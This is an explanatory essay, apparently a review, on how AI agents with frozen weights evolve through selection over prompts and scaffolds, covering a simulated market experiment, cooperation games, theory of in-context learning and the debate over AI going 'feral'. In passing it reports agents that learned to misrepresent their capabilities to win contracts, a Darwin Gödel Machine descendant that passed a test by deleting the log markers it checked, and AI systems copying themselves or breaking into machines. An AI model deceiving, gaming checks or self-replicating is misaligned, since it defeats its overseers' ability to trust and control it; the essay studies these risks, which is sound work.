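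The changes also seem to have helped the models use abilities they already had. All seven skills that DarwinX added for Terminal-Bench concern checking work, for example by working out a solution's requirements and testing the result against them. None adds knowledge of a subject. Zhang, Dai and colleagues didn't test the skills one at a time, so they can't say how much each contributed.

Part of the improvement comes from extra computation. On six tasks that Monet could solve only after evolution, it took twice as many turns as before and processed four times as much text. On the 69 tasks it could solve both before and after, the number of turns barely changed. Another scaffold on GPT-5.5 reached only 78.0 per cent at a higher effort setting, so more computation alone probably doesn't explain the result. The evolved code appears to help the agent keep working when a task needs it.

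Variants can still build up without training, because code that makes the same model solve more tasks is a heritable improvement, whether or not it adds to what the model could do in principle.

### Cost and the need for a reliable test

Selection among programs is expensive because each variant has to attempt many tasks. The DGM's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $275 for each new agent. Weng and colleagues estimate $13,000 for a SWE-bench run with 60 new agents, but $1,500 on Polyglot, where the tasks are simpler. Testing each change this thoroughly would be too expensive for an agent that rewrites its code after every working day.

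Tests that use less compute make it more likely that a variant survives by luck. Zhang, Dai and colleagues cite measurements in which the same agent's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, which is often as much as a single edit adds. An archive helps because a lucky variant doesn't replace the others, but only repeated testing can show which variants are really better.

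These searches also depend on benchmarks that can automatically check whether an agent succeeded. Zhang, Dai and colleagues claimed no results from evolving Monet on SWE-bench, because the signal available during the search measured whether the agent finished its run rather than whether it fixed the problem. Many jobs outside programming have only this kind of signal. A shop can easily count the conversations its refund agent closes, but checking automatically whether each refund was justified is much harder.

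Even a reliable test can't detect further improvement once a variant solves every task. This happened with the training tasks on TerminalWorld, where further progress would have required someone to supply harder ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer DGM run would keep improving.

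## Selection among agents that share one model

The searches that improved agents' code needed a benchmark to compare variants. A company that runs many copies of an agent might not need one. It could shut down the copies that lose money and start new ones with the prompts of those that make a profit. If selection works this way too, it requires neither model training nor a designer's score.

### Separating selection from rewriting

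In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. For a trait z, let w be the number of copies an individual leaves, w̄ the average of w, and Δz the amount by which the copies' trait differs from their parent's. The average then changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

The first term is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is the average change during copying, weighting each parent by the number of copies it leaves.

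Suppose three prompts lead an agent to use 200, 300 and 400 tokens per answer, and leave 2, 1 and 0 copies. The averages are 300 tokens per answer and one copy per prompt. The first term is (−100 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 100 × −1) / 3 = −66.7. If a model rewrites each prompt when copying it, and every rewrite adds 20 tokens per answer, the second term is (2 × 20 + 1 × 20 + 0 × 20) / 3 = +20. The average falls by 46.7 to 253.3, which matches the average for the three copies, which use 220, 220 and 320 tokens.

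Someone who saw only the two averages would underestimate selection here, because rewriting worked against it. In other cases, they could just as easily overestimate it. If each prompt had left one copy, rewriting alone would have raised the average to 320. In Brandon's case of biased inheritance among the refund agents, the two terms are +15 and −15, so they cancel.

A nonzero first term is weak evidence of selection, because in a small population some prompts will leave more copies than others by luck (neutral drift). Ruling out luck requires repeated runs and a comparison population in which parents are picked at random.

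### A market that bankrupts its agents

In each run of the experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. The same model had written these prompts as variations on one plain instruction. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

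Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer and let them write as much as they liked. The other charged them one unit per token written and did not penalize wrong answers.

An agent left the market when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The agents had no memory and got no feedback. Neither they nor the rewriting model had any information about what the market paid for, so no agent could plan a strategy.

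A third, neutral condition had no money. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and new agents with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced them.

These rules imply that an agent broke even at 80 per cent accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens per answer in the second. At the start, agents were right 37 per cent of the time and used about 310 tokens. The average agent in either market was therefore losing a little over 200 units a round, enough to go bankrupt in five rounds. The results below are averages over ten runs of each condition:

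| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy and token use also rose in the neutral condition. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but the model may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. The second term of the Price equation was therefore probably positive. Selection had to overcome that tendency in the token market, while in the accuracy market the tendency may have added to selection's effect.

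Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared each market's last round with the neutral condition's. Both changes in the token market were clearly due to selection. Selection also explained the higher accuracy in the accuracy market, though the statistical evidence was weaker (p = 0.041). The accuracy market's longer answers didn't differ reliably in length from the neutral condition's, so rewriting may explain them.

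If anything, the neutral condition probably overstates how much rewriting helped accuracy, because its prompts went through more rewrites. It replaced two agents a round, while the accuracy market replaced 0.74 on average.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, which neither rewarded nor penalized it. The model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Late prompts in the token market included lines like "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations".

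Biologists call two traits correlated if they change together because they share a basis, so selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between average token use and average accuracy was 0.82, and it was about as strong in the neutral condition as in the markets.

Suppose the three invented prompts also produce 40, 60 and 80 per cent correct answers. The number of copies each prompt leaves still depends only on the tokens it uses, but its covariance with accuracy is (−20 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 20 × −1) / 3 = −13.3. Mean accuracy therefore falls by 13.3 percentage points in one generation.

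The correlation in the experiment was a property of the model. Freezing the weights preserves such a correlation across generations, which makes the side effects of selection more predictable but doesn't prevent them. An operator who knows which traits are linked can test for the damage. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link that was already well known, and they warn that others may be harder to anticipate.

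The pressure to use fewer tokens is realistic, because most businesses pay for tokens or limit them. Inaccurate agents would soon fail where someone checks the answers. But a shop that put its refund agents on a tight token budget without checking their decisions might end up with agents that no longer look up the order before issuing a refund.

### One founder's descendants

Each run started with 20 lineages. In the neutral condition, chance alone reduced them to an average of 6.7, so a fall in the number of lineages doesn't by itself show selection. The token market replaced agents at almost the same rate as the neutral condition, 1.99 a round, but ended with an average of only 1.3 lineages. In eight of its ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The accuracy market also ended with fewer lineages than the neutral condition,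 despite replacing far fewer agents.

This kind of takeover can also spread lines that did not contribute to the founder's success, such as the polite greeting next to the refund line.

Selection changed the agents' conduct within 25 rounds of this experiment, although nobody trained a model or rated a prompt. This refutes the claim that only training can reliably favor one variant over another. But people wrote the payment rules and the rule for choosing parents, and Pilgrim and colleagues describe the design as close to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. They used one model and one kind of task, and first ran a pilot to calibrate settings such as the mutation instruction and the number of rounds. The experiment can't show how often real businesses replace and copy their agents in this way.

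Selection in the token market was also incomplete when the experiment ended. The average agent used 160 tokens an answer and was still losing 60 units a round.

### Cooperation and selfishness

The agents in these markets never interacted, but agents did in an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024), which Pilgrim and colleagues summarize. Its agents played a donor game, in which players repeatedly decide how much to give one another. In each of ten generations, the higher-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those on Gemini 1.5.

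All three models are now old, but the contrast is still useful because the same selection rule had opposite results on different frozen models. The experiment had no neutral condition, so it can't show how much of this was due to selection. One model may just have written more generous strategies each time, and another stingier ones.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They prompted three small recent models to write strategies for three games about shared resources, with either a selfish or a collective attitude. The model then turned each strategy into code. They generated 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game.

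They then simulated 512 users who could imitate one another. In each generation, user i compared payoffs with a random user j and copied j's choice of model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where π is a payoff scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two users with equal payoffs copied each other half the time, and even the largest possible gap raised the probability only to 73 per cent. This is mild selection, but it ran for 2,000 generations.

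In games with 64 players, 81 to 91 per cent of users ended up with the selfish attitude, and welfare fell to between 4 and 23 per cent on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best. In games with four players, 18 to 56 per cent of users still had the collective attitude at the end, and welfare was between 57 and 91 per cent.

Part of the difference comes from the rules of one game, in which contributions to a common pot are doubled and shared equally. A contributor gets back half of what it put in when there are four players, but only 3 per cent when there are 64. Willis and colleagues also point to selection among groups. A small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, and its members then earn more than those of other groups and attract imitators.

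Users could copy a peer's model as well as its attitude, so this didn't test selection among agents that share one model. They also drew a new strategy from the matching set instead of inheriting the peer's own. With 64 players, the selfish version of each model was still more common than its collective version in all three games, so a difference of one instruction seems to have mattered for every model.

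Other rules can favor cooperation. In Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, agents that harvest a shared resource can punish one another and vote on a common norm. They learn how their peers behaved and fared, then decide what to do, so no strategy is copied word for word from one agent to another. Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and this kind of learning can lead to cooperation on several models, though how well the agents sustain it depends on the model.

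### Bidders that rewrite themselves

An agent can also respond to competition without being replaced. In *Evolving Deception*, another 2026 experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues describe, Zonghao Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts, reflect on the results and rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their capabilities and won more contracts by doing so.

No agent's instructions replaced another's, so this was learning by individuals rather than selection among them. An operator could easily add selection by copying the most successful bidder's instructions to the other agents, which would spread whatever that bidder had learned about lying.

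Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare such mechanisms in a mathematical model. Individuals choose between two actions, taking the first with probability f. In each generation the environment rewards the first action with probability p and the second otherwise, and everyone who chose the wrong action leaves no offspring. A lineage grows fastest over time if f equals p, because it then has the best mix of members for both outcomes. Any other value costs it growth, by an amount Lo and Zhao call growth regret:

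R = p log(p / f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

In their main example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still follow the old one, with a regret of 0.081 per generation. Lo and Zhao calculate how long the population needs to reduce its regret to 1 per cent of that value:

- Under Darwinian evolution, behavior is fixed and the rare lineage has to outgrow the others. This takes about 145 generations.
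- Under Lamarckian evolution, members of the old lineage also learn. They close 10 per cent of the remaining gap in each generation and pass on the improvement, which takes about 22 generations.
- Under agent-directed evolution, they first generate variants of their behavior, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best, and learning then proceeds as before. This takes 6.2 generations with one variant at a time and 3.9 with ten.

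Pilgrim and colleagues' market is closest to the Darwinian case, though its prompts also mutated, and Lo and Zhao's model leaves out mutation. Ying and colleagues' bidders are closer to the agent-directed case. The exact numbers depend on the chosen settings, and the model assumes that every attempt moves in the right direction.

### Faster search for the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator the wrong target. Suppose 0.6 is still best for the lineage, but the evaluator selects whichever variant is closest to 0.7. The search approaches 0.7 at the same long-run rate at which it would have approached 0.6, and generating more variants makes it faster. The behavior starts at 0.4 and passes the true optimum at 0.6, after which the evaluator keeps rewarding it for moving away from that optimum. The evaluator's score improves steadily throughout, while the true regret settles at 0.023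 per generation.

Extra search can't correct this, because the evaluator judges every variant against the same target. In Lo and Zhao's real example, a descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers in its log that the test relied on.

In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the population, because the lineage that kept to 0.6 grows faster. With these numbers, the search would come within about 0.01 of the wrong target in eight generations. But the lineage at 0.6 grows only 0.023 faster per generation, so it would need roughly 400 generations to become common if it started at one in 10,000. Correction is slower when the wrong target is closer to the right one.

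This rescue depends on two conditions that deployed agents may not meet. First, some lineage has to keep the right behavior, which won't happen if the operator uses the same faulty evaluator for every copy. Second, lineages have to grow by doing what people want from them. In the token market, growth depended on cheap answers, so selection by actual results caused the error.

### Bred or feral

These experiments are relevant to a dispute about whether AI systems will evolve out of human control. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and armies will select among AI agents, and that selection tends to produce selfish agents.

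In an April 2026 paper in PNAS, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels defined evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes.

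The philosophers Boudry and Friederich had already responded to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). Boudry also criticized the new paper, in a PNAS letter of July 2026 and in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). The two sides agree on more than you would guess from the titles.

Both accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. Boudry and Friederich add that a process can be more or less Darwinian. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which places populations along several scales, such as how faithfully traits are inherited and how far an individual's own characteristics determine its success. The more that intelligent planners direct a process, the less typically Darwinian it is. Pilgrim and colleagues' market would fall in between, because people designed its rules but nobody looked at a prompt before the program copied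 it.

The sides differ more over how much protection human control provides. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. They argue that breeders can select for docility and obedience, so even a ruthless market need not produce selfish machines. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts evolutionary searches over prompts as domestication because people choose the benchmarks and control which prompts reproduce. That is a fair description of GEPA and Promptbreeder.

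Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can also go wrong. People can judge complex systems only by their behavior, and behavioral tests are bad at finding rare disasters. For example, if an agent fails catastrophically in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry largely grants this but replies that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics. This seems a weak defense against side effects, because the people who set the prices in the token market acted somewhat like breeders and got agents that were wrong nine times out of ten.

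The market is also hard to classify as either a breeder or an ecosystem scenario. This supports Rana and Singh's (2026) argument in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Rana and Singh would assess the agentic system around a model as well as the model's own capabilities.

According to the PNAS paper, even very simple replicators in open environments reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and manipulation. Boudry objects that deception in biology serves an interest, which exists only where an individual's future copies depend on the outcome. He thinks a deployed language model has no such interest, so it can only appear to deceive.

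That may be right for a single model that answers questions. It fits a population of copied prompts less well, because in Pilgrim and colleagues' market a prompt's future copies depended on what its agent did. If winning bidders' instructions were copied, a bidder's false claims about its abilities would involve a stake in Boudry's own sense. But this stake doesn't require the agent to want anything, and none of these experiments showed a general drive for self-preservation.

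They also disagree about how close the danger is. In announcing the PNAS paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research said agentic AI may soon lead to systems that meet every criterion for Darwinian evolution. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other machines to do so. They acknowledge that these abilities didn't evolve, but argue that they make an ecosystem scenario possible.

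Boudry thinks autonomous drives might emerge in the wild after "millions of rounds of selection and reproduction". He also rejects the PNAS paper's warning of a "Wuhan moment", because the virus behind COVID-19 had evolved in the wild for a very long time and today's AI has not. Müller and colleagues reply that their point was that people knew the routes to such a pandemic beforehand and could have regulated them. Agents became terse and inaccurate within 25 rounds, so a simple habit can change, usefully or harmfully, much sooner than Boudry's drives could emerge. How long a complex drive would take is unknown.

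Müller and colleagues want regulators to act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry distrusts this precautionary principle, which he blames for deaths from fossil fuels that nuclear power could have replaced. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents into the wild.

Such a ban wouldn't cover the simulated market, where a program did all the copying. The PNAS paper's other proposals go further. They would restrict replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and change selection pressures to disfavor deception. The term "model variants" would have to include prompts to cover agents with frozen weights, since all 1,751 agents in the market ran on the same model.

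## What a fixed model still rules out

In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, agents running on the same frozen model became accurate under one set of prices and inaccurate under another. This result is compatible with the view that frozen weights limit drift, because both kinds of agent were within the model's range from the start and selection only moved the population within that range. How much protection the range gives depends on how wide it is and on whether it limits the whole agent or only the model.

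### Three claims about what is fixed

"The model is fixed, so its behavior is fixed" can mean three things:

- The response to a given text is fixed. A model that reads exactly the same context twice assigns the same probabilities to the next token both times.
- The range over all texts is fixed. If someone listed every context the model could read, with the probabilities it would produce for each, the list would never change.
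- The behavior of the whole agent is fixed. Given the same task, the agent will do in October what it did in March.

The first claim is what frozen weights mean, although the output can still vary because the program picks tokens at random from those probabilities. The second follows from the first because the range is the set of all the responses.

The third claim doesn't follow. By October the scaffold may give the model different notes, and some of the agent's conduct doesn't involve the model, such as refunds that the scaffold's own code issues. Tools can also let an agent do things its model can't do alone. A calculator, for example, would presumably have corrected the market agents' arithmetic without any change to the weights.

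The second claim may still limit drift, but a fixed range can be very wide. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023) borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system. For a given starting text, a model's reachable set contains every output that some added prompt can produce. Using passages from Wikipedia, they searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that would steer the model to the correct next token. They succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time. Adding four tokens or fewer turned some of the model's least likely next tokens into the most likely.

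So an output can be very improbable in ordinary use and still be easy to elicit. However, eliciting a single token is very different from eliciting a consistent pattern of behavior.

### How context can make a rare behavior likely

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a related result about whole behaviors. They treat a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, one that shows some undesired behavior (P₋) and one that doesn't (P₊). Before the model has read anything, the undesired source has weight α:

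P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Any distribution over text can be split this way, for example by sorting the training data by source, so the split doesn't require two separate programs inside the model.

As the model reads, the weights of the two sources shift by Bayes' rule, as the beliefs of Griffiths and Kalish's learners did. If each sentence is r times as probable under the undesired source as under the other, the odds in favor of the undesired source after n sentences are

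α / (1 − α) × rⁿ

Suppose α is 0.0001 and each sentence is twice as probable under the undesired source:

| Sentences read | Weight of the undesired source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 14 | 62% |
| 20 | 99% |

The first ten sentences seem to change very little, but a handful more make the rare behavior the usual one. Making the behavior rarer initially helps less than one might expect. If better training reduced α to one in a million, the undesired source would pass 50 per cent at the 20th sentence instead of the 14th.

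The theorem itself uses a score for behavior that runs from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Let γ be a negative score that the undesired source never exceeds on average, and let β be the least that each further sentence from that source favors it, measured as an average logarithm of the ratio r. Then some text of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. In the example β is log 2, or about 0.69, so with ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 19 sentences.

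The result depends on several assumptions:

- α is above zero. If training removed a behavior completely, no amount of evidence could bring it back.
- The two sources stay distinguishable. However long the text already is, another sentence from the undesired source still favors that source by at least β on average.
- The undesired source goes on behaving badly whatever it reads.
- The context has room for the text.

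The theorem is also an existence proof. The text in the proof comes from the undesired source itself, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues instead trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, now an old model, to show the behavior and used its text. That text shifted the original model roughly as the theory predicts, within a few sentences. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model produces, and it assumes that every sentence has a true behavior score.

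Under some further assumptions, a standing instruction typical of the well-behaved source increases the amount of contrary text needed to make the model misbehave, roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. The model's own well-behaved replies have the same effect during a conversation.

Wolf and colleagues were considering hostile users, but their arithmetic also applies to an agent's notes. Each new episode starts again at a weight of α, here one in 10,000, and then the scaffold loads the notes. If 14 lines of the notes each favor free refunds by a factor of two, they raise the weight to 62 per cent before any user in that episode has pushed for anything. Another 14 lines that favor the shop's policy just as strongly would return the weight to one in 10,000, so the effect depends on how one-sided the notes are. Near-duplicate lines probably add less than the formula suggests, because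 after the first copy either source would be likely to produce the second.

### Universal computation with frozen weights

The range is even wider if the agent can store what it writes. Computer scientists describe the widest possible range with the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. A function is computable if some Turing machine can compute it, and a universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine's program.

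A model that reads texts of limited length and always gives the same answer to the same text falls short of this, because it can distinguish only finitely many situations. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an external memory is enough to remove the limit. He connected an existing Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a store of named values and ran this cycle:

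1. The program fetches the next prompt from memory and fills in any stored values it refers to.
2. The model produces a short text that specifies which symbol to write, which way to move along the tape and which prompt comes next.
3. Simple pattern-matching code saves these values to memory, and the cycle repeats.

Schuurmans used 15 stored prompts to represent the 15 states of a small universal Turing machine. The machine has only 29 distinct cases, so Schuurmans tested the model on all of them, and it gave the right output every time. Any longer computation is a sequence of these cases. The model can therefore run any program without any change to its weights, if the memory is large enough.

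The construction was brittle. It failed with some other models, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable results from instructions with an "else" branch. He restricted the surrounding code to operations too simple to be universal by themselves, so the code alone can't account for the universality. But in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) concede that needing this code weakened the result. They argue that a model can be universal without it, just by continuing from its own output.

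Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result about prompts in *Ask, and it shall be given*. They constructed a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For every computable function, there is a prompt that makes this transformer compute it on any input. The prompt lists simple instructions for computing the function, such as moving left or writing a 1. The transformer carries them out one at a time and records each step in its output. Qiu and colleagues designed this network for the proof and assumed exact arithmetic, so the result doesn't carry over to models trained on ordinary text.

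A computer's processor also has fixed circuits, and people keep giving it new programs. The second claim is true of a processor, but it doesn't rule out anything that any computer can do. Someone still has to write or find the program, though, and the universality proofs provide no evidence about how a model will respond to the text it usually gets.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

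Some recent work also makes the distinction between text and weights look less sharp. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which gathers information from the context, followed by a small network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues proved in *Learning without training* (2025) that removing the context and changing the network's first weight matrix can give exactly the same output as keeping the context.

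Let a be the attention layer's output for the current token alone, a_C its output with the context included, and W the weight matrix that comes next. The smallest change to W that replaces the context is

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Suppose a, a_C and W are single numbers, with a = 2, a_C = 3 and W = 4. The block passes on 4 × 3 = 12 with the context and 4 × 2 = 8 without it. The formula gives ΔW = 2, and (4 + 2) × 2 = 12, the same result as with the context. In a real block, ΔW is a rank-one matrix, so it changes the layer's response along only one direction of its input.

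Dherin and colleagues call this update implicit because no computer calculates or stores it. It also differs for each token, whereas training produces a single set of weights for all inputs. They show that the updates from successive context tokens can be written as steps of gradient descent, the method used in training, but acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written that way. The match with real training is exact only in a simplified network with specially chosen weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the formula and checks it on a five-layer transformer trained for linear regression, but leaves language models to later work.

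Freezing an agent's weights is less reassuring than it sounds, because an instruction file that loads at the start of every session has the same effect on the output as a small weight edit reapplied each time. But an operator can undo the file's effect by deleting it, which is an advantage over training.

### Learning from context compared with training

Freezing the weights would still remove most of the opportunity for change if training could teach a model much more than text in its context can, but direct comparisons are mixed. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared how well pretrained models could use the same information in new ways when they received it in context or through fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from context.

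However, fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a relation, such as from "Ann is Ben's mother" to "Ben's mother is Ann", if the relation was part of a larger body of knowledge. Fine-tuning also generalized better when the training data included inferences a model had drawn in context. Similarly, an agent that writes down its conclusions may pass on more than an agent that stores only raw facts, though this experiment didn't test that.

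*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages with exact grammars, which let the experimenters control what the model had to learn. Fine-tuning did better on new strings of the kind the model had learned from, and the two methods did equally well on other kinds. In-context learning depended more than fine-tuning did on which tokens the language used, even when the grammar was the same. That would be a weakness in an agent whose notes get paraphrased, since rewording them could change how well it learns from them.

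These results fit the comparison of GEPA with reinforcement learning, in which rewritten prompts usually did at least as well as training. Frozen weights don't seem to be much of an obstacle to learning moderate amounts of information that a model can already make sense of.

### Skills that text can't supply

The obstacle is more serious when the model has nothing to build on. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. They then tried to adapt the networks to new tasks by adding a prefix of six inputs or by changing the weights.

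The first task used a single coin that came up one way 20 per cent of the time. A soft prefix, made of adjustable numbers instead of real tokens, brought the networks to the best possible performance. No sequence of six actual coin flips did, although the theory implies that a long enough sequence would.

In the second task, the coin had a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. No prefix reached the best possible performance. Lengthening the soft prefix to 25 didn't help, but several ways of changing the weights did. This is because a prefix works as evidence about the bias. Mostly tails suggests a bias near 0.2, mostly heads suggests one near 0.8, and an even mix suggests 0.5. No sequence of flips can show that the bias must be either 0.2 or 0.8 and nothing in between.

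Genewein and colleagues conclude that a prompt can pick out a task that pretraining covered but may fail for mixtures of tasks and for tasks that require substantially new behavior. This fits the Bayesian picture, in which evidence multiplies a prior probability and so can't raise one that is zero. The coin networks are tiny, though, and a large language model could presumably use a sentence stating that the bias is 0.2 or 0.8. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to say what counts as substantially new for such a model.

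There are also proofs that no prompt can make a model do certain tasks. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that, under mild assumptions, there are sets of just two examples that no prompt of any length can make a one-layer transformer reproduce. Larger models have many more layers, so this result doesn't show where the limit is for a current agent.

Evolved scaffolds have improved agents mostly by making better use of abilities their models already had. An agent can get around a missing skill by calling a program that does the task, but a person or the agent itself has to be able to write that program.

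### Why the full range is hard to reach

An agent may never find a text that has a given effect, even if one exists. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that finding the best text prompt for a given model and task is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Evolutionary searches need only a prompt better than the current one, so this difficulty slows them less than it might seem to.

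Prompt length imposes a simpler limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ answers of 1,000 tokens. If the model always picks its most likely token, each prompt leads to one answer, so prompts of that length can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Yu and colleagues also prove that a short prompt's influence fades over a long answer.

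A prompt can also be too long. If it is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model gives nearly the same response to different questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Ordinary attention gives every token some weight, so a huge prompt leaves little for the question. Yu and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' proof, because the proof uses a specially constructed transformer. Its idealized attention can give irrelevant tokens zero weight, which probably explains much of the difference.

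These theorems don't establish the length at which real models start to fail, and they apply to one prompt at a time. An agent can split a long job into many calls and load different notes for each. A third result seems more relevant to agents that keep adding to their notes. The number of practice tasks has to grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length for success on those tasks to carry over reliably to new ones. If an agent's notes grow faster than the number of tasks they are based on, they may work only for those tasks.

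Ordinary use also tends to return a model to its default behavior. Most of what an agent reads and writes is routine work, which favors the well-behaved source in Wolf and colleagues' account. When agents' summaries lost a company's rule, the agents moved back toward what the model did without it, and some experimenters have measured a return to a model's default persona. But notes can counteract this tendency on every call.

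A fixed model therefore limits an agent's skills more than its conduct. Wolf and colleagues point out that pretraining text contains plenty of bad behavior, so a model starts with some chance of producing most kinds of misconduct. For example, a refund agent could start giving money away without learning any new skill.

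## Human culture on a nearly fixed genome

Over tens of thousands of years, people went from hunting and gathering to farming, cities and software, while their genes changed little. If that can happen with a nearly fixed genome, frozen weights may be a weak guarantee that an agent will stay close to how it began.

Human culture shows that a system's behavior can change a lot while its slowest-changing part barely changes. Predicting anything about agents from this is much harder, because such predictions depend on agents accumulating knowledge in roughly the way people do.

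### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. In his description, quoted in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018), someone invents a primitive tool and others copy it, perhaps for many generations, until someone improves it and others copy the improvement.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, emphasized that the same kind of brain lets the !Kung find water and make arrow poison in the Kalahari, the Inuit live on Arctic ice, and the Ache live in the forests of Paraguay. No one person could invent all the skills that any of these ways of life requires.

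Dual inheritance theory treats culture as a second inheritance system that runs beside the genetic one and interacts with it. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, gives two reasons to expect culture to change faster than genes, which are that people pass on improvements they have made deliberately and that they pass them to peers as well as to their children. Both reasons apply to agents that write and share notes.

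Some evolutionary psychologists give culture a much smaller role. According to Mesoudi and Thornton, these psychologists hold that genes contain programs that produce different behavior in different environments. This is the human version of the claim that a fixed model limits how an AI agent can behave. The view does not easily explain skills like making arrow poison, which newcomers to the Kalahari would have to learn from someone. *Game-Changing Innovations* also uses a computer model to show that culture can change abruptly and on a large scale without any biological change.

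### What counts as cumulative culture

Mesoudi and Thornton propose four core criteria:

1. Someone changes a behavior or its product.
2. Others learn the change socially.
3. The change improves performance.
4. These steps repeat and produce a sequence of improvements.

Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but they do not meet all four criteria because no meerkat improves on the habit. Homing pigeons do meet them. In one experiment, a bird that knew a route flew it with a naive partner, and then a new naive bird replaced the more experienced one. After five such replacements, the pairs flew shorter routes than birds that had flown without any replacements.

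Pigeons haven't built cities, so the core criteria can't explain human success by themselves. Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that the explanation lies in further features, which they had not found in any other species:

- Functional dependence: one skill requires another, as calculus requires arithmetic.
- Diversification: one lineage splits into several, such as the bow and the spear-thrower.
- Recombination: people combine ideas from different lineages, as many patents do.
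- Exaptation: a thing acquires a new use, as when shipbuilders hung rudders on hinges designed for castle doors.
- Niche construction: culture creates new standards of success, as cars did for rubber tires.

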